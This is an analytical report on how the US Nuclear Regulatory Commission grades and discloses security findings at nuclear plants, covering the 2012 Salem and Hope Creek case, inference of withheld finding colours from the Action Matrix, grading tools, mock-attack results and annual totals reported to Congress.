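On 15 November 2012 the NRC wrote to PSEG Nuclear, which runs the adjacent Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey, about a security problem there. *Salem and Hope Creek Nuclear Generating Stations* (2012) is an assessment follow-up letter, which tells a licensee that its standing has changed, and not the cover letter of an inspection report. It is a good example of what the NRC will publish about a serious security finding because it covers one from start to finish.

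Readers could put together this timeline from the letter:

- 19 December 2011: the date of the inspection report that first recorded "one or more greater-than-green inspection findings" in security
- 20 March 2012: the NRC sent the company its final decision on their significance
- 31 August: inspectors completed a follow-up inspection
- 12 October: the NRC issued its report, having concluded that the company's actions met the inspection's objectives
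- 1 October: the date from which the NRC counted both plants as back in Column 1.

The NRC filed the original inspection report under the docket numbers of the two Salem reactors only, but filed the follow-up report under neighbouring Hope Creek's as well. The problem may therefore have been found at Salem first and then raised questions about Hope Creek.

The letter contains far less than the NRC published about Vermont Yankee ten years earlier.

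| | Vermont Yankee, 2002 | Salem and Hope Creek, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Yellow | Worse than Green |
| Number of findings | One | "One or more" |
| Area of weakness | The guards' plan for responding to an attack | Not given |
| Extent | A broad problem with the programme | Not given |
| Temporary protection | In place and checked by an NRC specialist | Not given |
| Follow-up | Later reviews satisfactory, longer-term improvements begun | Follow-up inspection passed |

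The later letter is better on one point, because someone living near Salem could learn from it that the NRC had inspected the repairs under a named procedure and closed the matter. But they could not tell whether the company had fixed a gap in its paperwork or a weakness in its defences.

The public matrix was also slow. The NRC had documented the problem in December 2011, but the matrix first showed it on 6 August 2012, less than two months before the official date of the plants' return to Column 1. The delay was partly bad luck, because the new system started in the middle of the case. Under the rules of the time, a finding counted for at least four quarters, and that period had nearly ended by August.

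### Working out the colour at Salem

The NRC withholds the colour of a security finding but publishes the plant's column, which depends on the colours in all seven cornerstones. The other six cornerstones are public, so a reader can work out which column those six alone would produce and attribute any difference from the plant's actual column to security.

In its letter about Salem and Hope Creek, the NRC named the follow-up inspection as procedure 95002, which it described as being for "one degraded cornerstone or any three White inputs" in one broad area of performance. This is the inspection for plants in Column 3. A single White would have put the plants in Column 2 and a Red in Column 4, so the security finding was either a Yellow or a group of Whites that together had the same effect.

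*Responding to Regulatory Findings* (2013), a promotional account by the management consultancy ScottMadden, unintentionally narrows this down. It describes how the firm helped "a multi-unit nuclear operator" through a 95002 inspection after a security finding. The text does not name the client, but the file name includes "PSEG", and the details match the NRC's letter, including the return from Column 3 to Column 1. ScottMadden writes that "a" greater-than-Green violation put the station in Column 3. If there was only one, it was Yellow. ScottMadden may not have meant "a" to specify a single violation, so multiple White findings remain possible, but Yellow is the better guess.

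The brochure also gives more detail about the problem than the NRC's letter does. According to ScottMadden, client teams reviewed documents and physically inspected the site to find every instance of "the items in question", then set up a new programme for finding and controlling such items. The firm also describes a cultural problem, in that station staff needed to better understand how much security mattered to plant safety. The NRC kept these details secret, but ScottMadden had different incentives because it was selling a service.

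ScottMadden's account suggests that PSEG had a strong reason to improve apart from publicity, which Reyes had argued would give licensees an additional one. If PSEG failed the 95002 inspection, it would face a much more intrusive one, and ScottMadden put the cost of preparing for that and dealing with its consequences at $100 million to $200 million. The company assembled four teams, trained staff across the site and held a mock inspection before the real one. ScottMadden had an interest in making the stakes sound high, and it's hard to separate the inspection's effect from the publicity's, since the column became public during the project. But the NRC had triggered the follow-up while the matrix still left security out, so licensees faced consequences even when the public could not see them.

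### What the column gives away now

The NRC has since made the hidden colours easier to infer. Under the October 2024 edition of its *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, a plant could enter Column 3 with either one Yellow or three Whites in the same cornerstone. A reader who saw a plant in Column 3 because of security could not tell which it had. If security was the plant's only problem, Column 2 already meant only one or two Whites.

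On 14 May 2026 the NRC changed the rules for assigning plants to columns. A plant with only Whites now goes no higher than Column 2, however many it has. One Yellow puts it in Column 3, and several Yellows or one Red put it in Column 4. A White that the licensee found itself no longer moves the plant out of Column 1. *Change Notice 26-022* (2026), which lists the revisions, attributes this last change to a Commission order. It does not discuss what the new columns would reveal about security.

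Someone who knows the NRC's new rules can now read the colour of an open greater-than-Green security finding from the table below.

| Worst result in the other six cornerstones | Plant in Column 1 | Plant in Column 2 | Plant in Column 3 | Plant in Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | White, found by the licensee | White | Yellow | Red, or several Yellows |
| White, found by the NRC | – | White | Yellow | Red, or several Yellows |
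| One Yellow | – | – | White | Yellow or Red |
| Red, or several Yellows | – | – | – | Any colour |

Suppose a plant with the greater-than-Green label in security and Green results in everything else moves from Column 1 to Column 3. Under the 2024 rules the cause could have been a Yellow or three Whites, but under the present rules it has to be a Yellow. The label hides the colour completely only when another cornerstone already has a Red or several Yellows, because the plant is then in Column 4 whatever its security results.

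The greater-than-Green label conceals even less for performance indicators. In 2007 the NRC dropped two of its three security indicators because inspectors covered those subjects directly. According to the NRC's basis document, the remaining one has no Yellow or Red level because the agency saw no way to tie a particular score to the risk, so a greater-than-Green result on that indicator can only be White.

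Comparing a plant's label with its column in the matrix can mislead in a few ways. The findings page that the NRC published in 2012 showed the worst result of the previous four quarters, but under a 2023 rule a finding can drop out of the matrix as soon as the licensee passes the follow-up inspection. If the findings page still works that way, a plant could have the label and be in Column 1 because the finding is closed. A plant can also stay in Column 4 after its findings are closed, until it has met its commitments to the NRC. The agency sometimes departs from the matrix too, and announces when it does. A careful reader would check the dates and, for any plant above Column 1, the notes that the NRC publishes beside the matrix.

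The agency clearly intends to keep the colours secret. In its current manual, it forbids staff to give the number or colours of security findings in a public assessment letter. They may write only that there are "one or more greater-than-Green security inputs". But they must report any change in the plant's column in the same letter.

This conflict is hard to avoid in a system designed for predictable responses, an aim that the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023) restates. Anyone who can predict the response from the result can also infer the result from the response. The NRC could prevent this by taking security out of the matrix again, but then outsiders would no longer see that a plant was under closer inspection because of its security. It could also merge some columns on the public page, but that would make the safety results less specific as well.

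The leak probably does little harm, because an attacker can already see from the label which plant has a problem. Often there is nothing to infer, as in 2025, when the NRC recorded no greater-than-Green security findings at any plant. If the agency accepts that outsiders can deduce a Yellow finding, it has little reason to forbid its staff from stating the color.

People who live near a plant can also learn something from the inference, if they are patient and know the NRC manual well. They can often work out the grade, which the NRC used to print in the table, but not the area of weakness, which it used to describe in a sentence or two. They also have less opportunity to ask. When a plant has been in Column 3 or worse, the NRC normally has to hold a formal public meeting with the licensee. Under the manual, this requirement does not apply if security is the only reason the plant was in that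 column, because staff could not discuss the problem at the meeting.

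## How a security finding gets its colour

A patient reader can sometimes work out from a plant's column that its security finding was Yellow. The meaning of that colour depends on how the NRC assigns it, which takes much more judgement for security findings than for reactor safety findings.

### No probability for an attack

When inspectors find a fault in a plant's safety equipment, NRC analysts can usually use a computer model of the plant to calculate how much the fault raised the risk of an accident. A finding traditionally becomes White when the fault raises the yearly chance of core damage by one in a million, Yellow at one in 100,000 and Red at one in 10,000. Engineers have long records of how often pumps fail and power lines go down, though they can still dispute the models.

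The NRC cannot do this for security because two of the necessary numbers are missing, according to its staff paper *Recommended Revisions to the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (SECY-25-0087, 21 October 2025). Nobody knows how often attackers would strike or how often guards would fail to stop them. Analysts could treat an attack as certain, with a probability of 1.0, but the staff consider that figure inaccurate and overly conservative.

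Inspectors grade a security failure by comparing it with written descriptions of more and less serious ones. The staff call their latest criteria "qualitative, but objective". Clear criteria can help inspectors agree on a grade, but it is hard to check whether the grade is right because there is practically no record of armed attacks on US plants to compare it with.

### The first tools and the GAO's criticism

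The NRC issued its first procedure for grading security findings in April 2000 and replaced it with an interim one in February 2001. According to the revision history in the NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), it did so because the original was "incompatible with assessing the significance of inspection findings". Vermont Yankee's Yellow finding dates from when the interim procedure was in use.

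In September 2003 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency (now the Government Accountability Office, GAO), reported in *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* that inspectors often minimised security problems by classing them as "non-cited violations". This is the NRC's normal category for a violation behind a Green finding, at the low end of the scale. The licensee did not have to reply in writing, and inspectors did not have to verify the repair. At one plant, guards had let several people into the protected area without physically searching them, although detectors had picked up metal in their clothing.

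Inspectors could use the category if a problem had not come up often or had done no direct and immediate harm. A lack of immediate harm is a poor test for security, because nearly every lapse is harmless until someone attacks.

The NRC (2003) replied in October, in letters from its chairman, Nils Diaz, to the GAO and two members of Congress. Diaz wrote that the GAO had drawn broad conclusions from "relatively minor, isolated problems" that the NRC itself had found at several sites. He also rejected the complaint that the agency had suspended its routine security inspections after September 2001. He wrote that inspectors had switched to checking the new protections the NRC had ordered and were spending considerably more hours on site. Diaz did not mention non-cited violations in the letters, and he left the specific replies to an enclosure.

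He had a fair point about the inspectors' hours. But the problems were "relatively minor" by the NRC's own grading, which the GAO had questioned. In 2003 outsiders could still read short public descriptions of security findings and judge the grades for themselves, but by 2004 they no longer could.

### The significance screen and the worksheets

Until July 2026, inspectors used the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2022) and its earlier editions. The agency marked the procedure as sensitive until September 2018, so for years outsiders could not read the rules for assigning colours either.

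For a few kinds of failure, inspectors followed a fixed decision tree. Suppose a guard left a paper copy of the plant's security plan on a desk in an unlocked building on the licensee's land, outside the protected area. The finding would be Green if the paper lay there for up to an hour and White if longer. The NRC introduced this tree because managers' discretion had not produced consistent grades, according to its *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026).

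Most other failures went to one of two tools. The "significance screen" was for four kinds of serious event:

- a weapon or explosive that got past a search and into the protected area
- an unsearched vehicle close enough to do serious damage if it carried a bomb
- several guards found inattentive at the same time
- an actual event in which a faulty security system could have let someone in undetected, after the licensee had missed the fault or failed to correct it.

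The inspector rated the weakness's impact on the plant's protection as low, medium or high, worked out how long the weakness had lasted, and looked up the colour in a table.

| Duration of the weakness | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | Green | Green | White |
| 30 days to a year | Green | White | White |
| A year or more | White | White | Yellow |

Most of the security findings that ended up worse than Green came through this screen.

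The inspector assessed every other finding with worksheets, listing each element of the security programme that the failure had affected, sorting the elements into three tiers of importance, and noting how far into the site the weakness reached. A scoring table converted these entries into points. A total of up to 6 points made the finding Green, 7 to 15 White, 16 to 25 Yellow, and 26 or more Red.

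The point total depends on how many elements the inspector decides to count, even in the NRC's own worked example. In that example, a licensee had trained its guards on a new weapon with a target of the wrong size, and ten officers serving as armed responders did not meet the required standard. The NRC lists effects on both the guards' training and the plant's strategy for responding to an attack, but scores only two training elements, for a total of 3 points and a Green. Scoring the two response elements as well would have added between 2 and 5 points, depending on their tiers, and a total of 7 was enough for a White. The NRC may have left them out because inspectors were supposed to count only the immediate cause of a weakness, but it does not explain the omission.

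### Two arguments over White in 2022

The same question divided NRC staff in a real case in 2022. A member of the public walked into a plant's protected area through an unlocked door in an adjacent building. Guards detected the intruder immediately and responded. Some staff thought the guidance supported counting related failures that had made the lapse worse, and they rated the finding White. Others counted only failures directly connected with the lapse and rated it Green. The NRC settled on Green after what it describes as significant internal effort.

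In another case that year, an inspector found that a licensee had not properly maintained a vehicle barrier that relied on natural terrain. A vehicle bomb of the size the plant had to withstand could have got past it. The NRC first graded the finding White. Staff and the licensee, with help from contractors, then spent a good deal of time on the final grade, which was also Green. The procedure had given inspectors no way to consider how hard the weakness was to spot or how directly it affected the plant's defences.

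The NRC did not name either plant. Someone who saw only the colours would have believed that inspectors had found something of very low significance at each plant. They would not have known that a stranger had walked in, that a truck bomb could have got past the barrier, or that NRC staff had seriously considered a White finding. A White finding would have been labelled greater-than-Green in the public tables, and the plant would normally have moved to Column 2 and received extra inspections.

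The staff believe both Greens were correct, but they complained that the work was out of proportion to such a minor result. The complaint is slightly odd, since nobody could be sure the result was minor until the work was done. Still, if trained staff can spend months disagreeing about an intruder whom the guards caught at once, the line between Green and White is not very firm.

The pressure on a disputed grade also comes mostly from the licensee, which can argue for a better grade before NRC managers and then appeal against the final colour. Neighbours and campaign groups, who might argue for a worse grade, do not have the facts of a security finding. This does not mean that licensees usually win. Vermont Yankee's operator, for example, contested its Yellow and lost.

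### The replacement grid

NRC staff surveyed the agency's security inspectors in March 2023 and set up a working group that September. They held six public meetings in 2024 and 2025, where people from the industry complained that the tools were complex and subjective. Members of the public urged the agency to keep the grading robust.

In SECY-25-0087, the staff proposed replacing both the screen and the worksheets with a single grid. The grid appears in a draft of the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors*, which the staff enclosed with the paper.

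| Impact on the plant's protection | Exploitability: Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | Green | Green |
| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

"Likelihood of exploitability" is how likely attackers of the kind in the design basis threat would be to discover and use the weakness. The inspector considers who or what the failure involved, how long it lasted, how easily someone could notice it, and how much of the alarm system around the protected area it affected. A flaw in the licensee's procedures is Level I if it lasted less than 30 days, Level II if it lasted up to a year, and Level III if it lasted longer. A weakness recorded only in Safeguards Information is Level I, one that people with access to the site could notice is Level II, and one that anyone could spot from public information is Level III.

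The staff distinguish flaws in a procedure from one-off mistakes by people who ignored a good procedure. An attacker can discover a bad procedure by watching the site or getting help from an insider, but can hardly predict a one-off mistake. Repeated small failures do not add up to a worse grade, although inspectors may take the repetition as a sign that the programme is flawed.

Impact is how much the weakness would reduce the plant's ability to fight off an attack. It is low if one armed guard cannot respond, medium if several cannot, and high if a full shift cannot.

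When more than one description fits the same failure, the inspector averages the exploitability levels and rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. For impact, the inspector uses the worst level that applies.

In one of the draft's examples, a guard searching a contractor's vehicle misses a firearm in one of its compartments, and the vehicle enters the protected area. An employee escorts the contractor the whole time but does not know about the gun.

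1. The failure involved a visitor under escort, which is Level III.
2. It was not easy to observe or predict, which is Level I.
3. The average of 3 and 1 is 2, so the exploitability is Level II.
4. A weapon entered the protected area, so the impact is high.
5. High impact at Level II is White.

If the inspector had left out the second step, the exploitability would have been Level III and the finding Yellow. That step is debatable, because a contractor who had hidden the gun on purpose would have known it was there but could not have known that the guard would miss it.

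The NRC defends averaging as more realistic, because a factor that makes a weakness harder to exploit can offset one that makes it easier. It does not average impact, because each level of impact includes the ones below it. This reasoning is sound up to a point, but averaging can hide a lot. In another of the examples, a weakness that lasted more than a year drops from Level III to Level II because it was not readily observable. Secrecy therefore affects the grade, and a licensee that protects its plans well can get a less severe colour for the same weakness. The staff intend this as credit for the licensee's precautions against insiders.

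Six of the grid's nine cells are Green, compared with three in the old screen. The new tool may not be twice as lenient, because it also covers the lesser failures that used to go to the worksheets, and some cells will come up far more often than others. But the grid has no Red cell, so even a weakness that let attackers destroy a complete target set, and that anybody could have spotted for years, would be Yellow. For the rare failures that do not fit the grid, inspectors can use a separate procedure based on qualitative judgement, which is presumably now the only way they can reach a Red.

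### The test on 35 old findings

The staff tried the grid on 35 findings that inspectors had graded with the screen or the worksheets. The sample included all such findings from 2024 and a selection from 2020 to 2023 that had gone through the screen. The grid produced the original colour for 33 of the 35.

This is weaker support than it sounds. The staff wanted to replace the old tools because they were subjective, so matching the old results mainly shows that grades will not change much. The NRC also did not report how many of the 35 were Green. Most security findings are, so a tool that graded everything Green might have matched the old results nearly as often. Having several inspectors grade the same findings separately would have tested consistency most directly, but the staff did not report doing that.

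The other two findings are better evidence, because the old tools gave very different results for nearly identical failures. At two plants, the licensee had left the backup power supply for its security systems out of order for more than a year. Both licensees had the fault in their maintenance records but had not recognised how much it mattered. At one plant, the outside power supply failed and the security systems lost all power for several hours. At the other, an inspector found the fault before anything happened.

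The plant with the power cut got a Yellow and the other plant got a Green. Inspectors could use the screen for a faulty security system only after an actual event, so they used it only for the plant with the power cut. The screen gave a Yellow only for a high impact lasting at least a year, so the inspectors must have rated that plant's fault that way. They used the worksheets for the other plant's fault, which scored too few points for a White.

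Attackers who began by cutting the power could have entered either plant without setting off an alarm, and the staff note that mock attacks commonly begin with this kind of power loss. But someone following the public tables would have believed that security was much worse at the first plant, because they would have seen its greater-than-Green label and could have guessed from its place in Column 3 that the finding was Yellow. The tables misled people living near the plant with the Green finding more than those living near the first plant.

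The power cut mattered because one plant's security systems were down for hours, but it did not affect how well either licensee had maintained its equipment.

On the new grid, both findings are White. The fault affected more than three quarters of the barrier around the protected area (Level III), had lasted more than a year (Level III), and was visible to anyone with access to the site or its records (Level II). The average is 2.67, which rounds to Level III, and the staff rated the impact as medium. If the fault had lasted slightly less than a year, the average would have been 2.33 and both findings would have been Green.

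The two plants get the same grade because the power cut no longer counts. The grade is White rather than Yellow because of a separate choice to treat a significant failure of the detection system as only a medium impact. On the old screen, losing all the alarms around the protected area was a high impact. With a high impact, both plants would have received a Yellow.

### From proposal to practice

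The commissioners never voted on the grid. Commissioner Ho Nieh argued in his vote on a different paper (*Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, 2025) that the Commission should trust the staff to maintain the ROP on their own. The Commission had begun requiring its approval for changes about ten years earlier, when, Nieh believed, inspection staff were less used to thinking in terms of risk. The commissioners adopted Nieh's approach in an order of 26 January 2026, by which time he was chairman.

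On 11 June the commissioners let the staff withdraw SECY-25-0087, on the grounds that changes to the grading procedures no longer needed their approval (NRC, *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-25-0087*, 2026). The staff only had to notify them before making the change. The new procedure, the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), took effect on 9 July with the same grid as the draft. The staff can now change what a colour means without a vote by the commissioners, though outsiders can at least read the current rules.

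Under the final procedure, unlike the draft, a failure that does not reach even the "low" level of impact is "minor", so it does not count as a finding. For example, leaving less sensitive kinds of Safeguards Information unsecured used to be Green and is now minor. The staff had proposed the new threshold for both safety and security in the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a paper of 6 February. They pointed out that licensees would still have to correct the problems. At least one member of staff formally objected to the change, but the NRC put the objection and its response in a non-public enclosure.

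A fall in the number of Green security findings after July 2026 could therefore come from the new threshold as well as from better security. Since 2015 the NRC has recorded about 70 per cent fewer greater-than-Green results a year, across safety and security together, than it did between 2000 and 2014. The NRC attributes much of that fall to improvements at the plants, but says some of it came from re-evaluating the thresholds for security, without saying how much.

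## Annual totals and mock-attack results reported to Congress

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to send Congress a security report each year. The report must describe the results of each "security response evaluation", meaning each mock attack, and whatever the licensee did to correct problems. The Act doesn't require the report to cover ordinary security inspections, but the NRC voluntarily includes national totals for them. Those totals are the public's only regular view of how the industry as a whole is doing on security.

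The NRC's secrecy policy covered even nationwide figures until the commissioners reconsidered it on 1 May 2006, according to the first of the agency's yearly reports, the *Annual Status Report on the Results of the Security Inspection Program*.

### The public and non-public versions

For 2006 the NRC prepared a public report and two nonpublic documents. The public report (NRC, 2007) gave totals for power plants. A longer version, marked as Safeguards Information, also had a table of findings at each plant and an appendix sorting them by state. A Confidential addendum covered mock attacks at two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, that handle highly enriched uranium.

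The NRC has since released a redacted copy of the longer version (NRC, 2007). Pages 17 to 30, which held the plant-by-plant table, are missing and marked "EX. 3", presumably the freedom-of-information exemption for records that another statute protects. That exemption would probably be harder to use for the 2025 details, which are only security-related information. The NRC now promises Congress a classified version only "if needed".

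Members of Congress have had better access than the public. In 2007 the NRC offered them the full inspection reports on mock attacks on plants in their own state or district, and made a similar offer to the officials who deal with the agency on behalf of state governors.

### Inspections and findings since 2004

The totals mix two grading scales. Most findings at plants get a colour, but the NRC uses four severity levels for violations that had actual consequences, hampered its oversight or were wilful. Level I is the most serious, and the NRC classes both Level IV violations and Green findings as having very low significance. Violations at fuel factories get only severity levels.

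The table draws on the NRC's reports for 2005, 2006 and 2025 and its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024. The 2015 figures come from the trade newsletter RadWaste Monitor.

| Period | Sites covered | Inspections | Findings | Green or Level IV | Higher grades | Of these, greater-than-Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2004 to December 2005 | Plants | 141 | 104 | 99 | 5 | 3 |
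| 2006 | Plants | 298 | 73 | 67 | 6 | 2 |
| 2006 | Plants and fuel factories | 312 | 82 | 73 | 9 | Not given |
| 2015 | Plants and fuel factories | 242 | 138 | 136 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | Plants | 170 | 121 | 119 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | Plants and fuel factories | 180 | 123 | 121 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | Plants | 156 | 61 | 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | Plants and fuel factories | 162 | 64 | 62 | 2 | 0 |

The first report's summary gives 114 findings, but the counts for each grade and the detailed tables both add up to 104, so 114 is probably a misprint.

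The two rows for 2006 come from different documents. The NRC left the fuel factories' results out of the public version, but anyone with both documents can work out by subtraction that there were 14 inspections and nine findings, three of them above the lowest grade. The colours hidden in the Action Matrix could likewise be worked out from other information the NRC released. The agency now publishes the fuel factories' totals.

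The raw counts don't reliably show whether plants have become more secure, because the NRC keeps changing what it inspects. The NRC averaged 0.24 findings per plant inspection in 2006 and 0.71 in 2024, but it added regular cybersecurity inspections in 2022, and these accounted for 56 of the 121 findings in 2024.

### How much the two-level label conveys

Almost every finding gets the lowest grade, so readers learn little from a label that separates only the lowest grade from the rest. In information theory, the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. It carries less on average when one answer is much more likely, because a reader could usually have guessed it.

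For the plant findings of 2006, the calculation goes like this:

1. Six of the 73 findings were above the lowest grade, a share of 0.082. The other 67 make up a share of 0.918.
2. The information in each result is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by its share. That is 3.60 bits for a higher grade and 0.12 bits for the lowest.
3. Weighting each figure by its share gives 0.082 × 3.60 + 0.918 × 0.12, or about 0.41 bits per finding.

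This overstates what the public could have learned from the label, even if the NRC had already been using it in its public tables. Four of the six were violations with a severity level, and the greater-than-Green label applies only to colours. Counting only colours, the figure for 2006 is about half as large.

| Plant findings | 2006 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher grades among all findings | 6 of 73 (0.41 bits) | 2 of 121 (0.12 bits) | 2 of 61 (0.21 bits) |
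| Greater-than-Green among coloured findings | 2 of 63 (0.20 bits) | 1 of 116 (0.07 bits) | 0 of 57 (0 bits) |

Every coloured finding in 2025 was Green, so the colours did not distinguish one plant with findings from another. The NRC also recorded two violations more severe than Level IV that year, serious enough for what it calls escalated enforcement. Neither had a colour, so anyone relying on colours would have missed both.

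The NRC withheld almost no information in these years by reporting White, Yellow and Red findings together. It described all six of the higher-grade findings in 2006 as "low to moderate", which is the definition of White, so publishing the exact colours would have added no information that year. It would have added none in 2025 either. Readers lose more information within Green, which covers both trivial lapses and the stranger who walked into a protected area through an unlocked door.

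Naming the area of each finding, as the staff recommended in 2006, would have given readers much more information. The 61 plant findings of 2025 fell into eight areas. The same calculation gives about 1.7 bits per finding, even though two thirds of the findings were in cybersecurity.

An average also understates how informative a rare warning is. At the 2006 rate of two in 63, a greater-than-Green label carries about 5 bits of information when it appears, and people living nearby would certainly want to know about it. The label is a reasonable warning, but it's nearly useless for comparing plants that haven't received it.

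### How the NRC rates a mock attack

To plan a force-on-force inspection, inspectors walk the site, study the guards' positions and work through attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with advice from members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attacking force carries out the scenarios against a second set of guards while the normal shift continues to protect the plant. Both sides use simulated weapons, typically with lasers and sensors that register hits.

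The NRC gives each exercise one of four ratings:

- **Effective:** the licensee carried out its approved defensive strategy effectively.
- **Marginal:** the guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers got to part of it before the guards stopped them.
- **Ineffective:** the licensee did not show that it could carry out its strategy effectively.
- **Indeterminate:** something distorted the exercise so badly that the NRC could not judge the outcome. This can happen even when the guards win, if they did so by methods that were not in their plan or training.

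The results below come from the NRC's report for 2015, the 2023 edition of its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*, and the reports for the next two years. They include a few exercises at fuel factories.

| Year | Exercises | Effective | Indeterminate | Marginal | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 44 | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 35 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 38 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
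| 2025 | 33 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

From 2018 to 2025 the NRC rated eight exercises ineffective, and all eight led to Green findings. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (SECY-26-0015, 2026) describes an ineffective exercise as a failure of the plant's protective strategy. It seems odd to give such a failure the same Green rating as leaving a copy of the security plan on a desk for an hour.

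The NRC has two reasons that partly explain this. Pauses and simulated effects can distort an exercise, so losing one is weak evidence that the plant would lose a real fight. Since a 2014 revision, the grading procedure has also given plants credit for strong overall security. Inspectors can separately grade any other failure they find during the exercise.

But the distortions can also favour the defenders. Since January 2016 the NRC has told licensees of exercises 9 to 15 months ahead, up from 8 to 12 weeks, while real attackers would give no notice. The NRC gave Vermont Yankee its Yellow finding despite the same objection about artificial conditions. Today a plant could lose an exercise and show nothing worse than Green in the public tables.

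The NRC calls the number of ineffective exercises stable, which is fair. They have averaged one a year since 2018, and at that rate chance alone would produce two or more in about one year in four, so the two in 2025 are no evidence that security performance has declined.

Pooling small numbers like these over several years makes them easier to interpret but can hide a trend. In 2008, UCS criticized the NRC's report for 2007 for this, because it gave only a single three-year total of 10 findings from 66 force-on-force inspections. UCS pointed out that yearly counts of 6, 3 and 1 would mean something very different from 1, 3 and 6. It asked the NRC to publish both annual and three-year totals, and argued that an industry-wide trend would not tell an attacker which plants had problems.

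The earlier reports give nearly enough information to solve UCS's puzzle. They record three findings from the first 23 inspections and two from the next 21, which leaves five for the last 22 if the NRC counted the same way throughout. This pattern is closer to UCS's worrying version than to its reassuring one, but a difference of two or three findings could easily be chance.

Those early reports also contained a more concrete measure, the number of times the attackers damaged or destroyed a complete target set. It was zero in 128 exercises up to the end of 2006.

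### The changes approved in April 2026

On 3 April 2026 the commissioners approved a smaller security inspection programme that needs about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). Their written order to the staff is dated 2 April.

The staff had proposed the cuts in SECY-26-0015, estimating that routine security inspections would fall from 287 hours a year for each plant to between 149 and 170. Two new procedures replace eight of the existing 11, and cybersecurity inspections take place every three years instead of every two. More than half of the reduction comes from mock attacks, which fall from 131 hours a year to between 48 and 69. The staff acknowledged that inspectors might miss more violations in lower-risk areas, and that with fewer cybersecurity inspections, problems that licensees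 had missed could go undiscovered for longer.

After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop running mock attacks and will only observe one exercise that the licensee runs. Until then, licensees can write the attack scenarios themselves, but the NRC still chooses the target set, the direction of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and must approve the scenarios. The commissioners ordered the staff to explain by June 2028 how the transition will work, and to look for problems that might arise once the NRC no longer supplies the laser equipment and mock attackers.

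The staff wanted two exercises per inspection because a single exercise can end quickly or test only one line of attack. The commissioners kept to one NRC-led exercise, plus a separate inspection of an exercise run by the licensee.

Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor regulation office, told Nuclear News (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026) that licensees know their plants better than the agency does, so their involvement will make the scenarios more realistic. It could, but licensees also have an interest in scenarios that their guards can handle. The 2005 act requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results. The agency's right to approve scenarios serves that purpose for now, but how well it can limit those conflicts after 2028 will depend largely on whether it keeps that right.

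The tests may also become narrower. The staff planned to adopt an industry-developed scoring system that limits how many features of the design basis threat one scenario can combine. They also planned to stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow unguarded openings. They admitted that people might conclude the exercises no longer covered the whole threat.

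The NRC is dropping the ratings "effective" and "ineffective", which is the biggest loss for the public. An ineffective exercise will also no longer count as a finding in itself. The staff noted that they would have to redesign the annual report because there would be no formal outcomes to include. According to the NRC, the new procedure was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, so the report for 2026 may be the last with any ratings.

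The argument for dropping pass-or-fail grades is that they encouraged licensees to argue over scenarios instead of learning from their mistakes. Groom said that without grades, both sides concentrate on what they can gain from the exercise. That is plausible, and reducing paperwork was clearly not the main reason, since the staff expected to save only about two hours per case. But the NRC could stop grading exercises and still publish what happened in them, for example by bringing back its count of destroyed target sets. Congress still requires a description of each exercise's results.

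### Why did findings fall by 48 per cent in 2025?

The NRC recorded 64 findings in 2025, down from 123 the year before. It attributed the decline to a lapse in government funding, which stopped routine security inspections from 1 October to 12 November, and to its move towards inspections that concentrate on the greatest risks. It also cited large drops in findings on cybersecurity, access control and equipment.

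Fewer inspections explain very little of the fall in findings. The number of plant inspections dropped by 8 per cent, from 170 in 2024 to 156 in 2025, but one inspection can complete several procedures, and inspectors completed 285 procedures in both years. The mix of procedures changed, with fewer checks on equipment and more on security plans. If each type of procedure had produced findings at its 2024 rate, the 2025 mix would have yielded about 117 findings at plants, but the NRC recorded 61.

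Inspectors may have checked less in each inspection, though. In June 2025 the NRC told them to examine only the minimum number of samples each procedure required, unless a licensee was performing badly. A procedure counts as complete whether inspectors check the minimum or many more, so the total of 285 would not reflect any such reduction.

The standard for recording a finding may also have become stricter. At some point the NRC expanded an existing process for resolving issues of very low significance to include security, which may have kept some security issues out of the count. The new threshold for minor issues did not contribute, because the commissioners approved it only in an order of 25 March 2026.

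Better security probably accounts for part of the fall. Findings had already dropped by 28 per cent in 2024, before the guidance on minimum samples. Cybersecurity findings fell from 56 to 41 in 2025 with almost the same number of inspections, and licensees are likely to improve as they get used to fairly new requirements.

The drop in other areas is harder to explain that way. Outside cybersecurity, findings fell by 69 per cent, from 65 to 20, with declines in nine areas, including access control, fitness for duty and the choice of target sets. Plants could have improved in all nine in the same year, but a change in how inspectors worked seems more likely. The mock-attack results don't suggest a sudden improvement either, although there were too few attacks to rule one out.

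The NRC could settle much of this without naming a plant by publishing the number of samples inspected under each procedure before and after June 2025. If findings per sample stayed level, inspectors were checking less. If the rate fell, the number of issues inspectors noticed but did not record as findings would help explain why. A rise in that number would suggest a higher threshold for recording findings, and a fall would suggest better security. The annual report for 2025 includes neither the sample counts nor the number of unrecorded issues.

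## Objections from watchdog groups and Congress, and the NRC's replies

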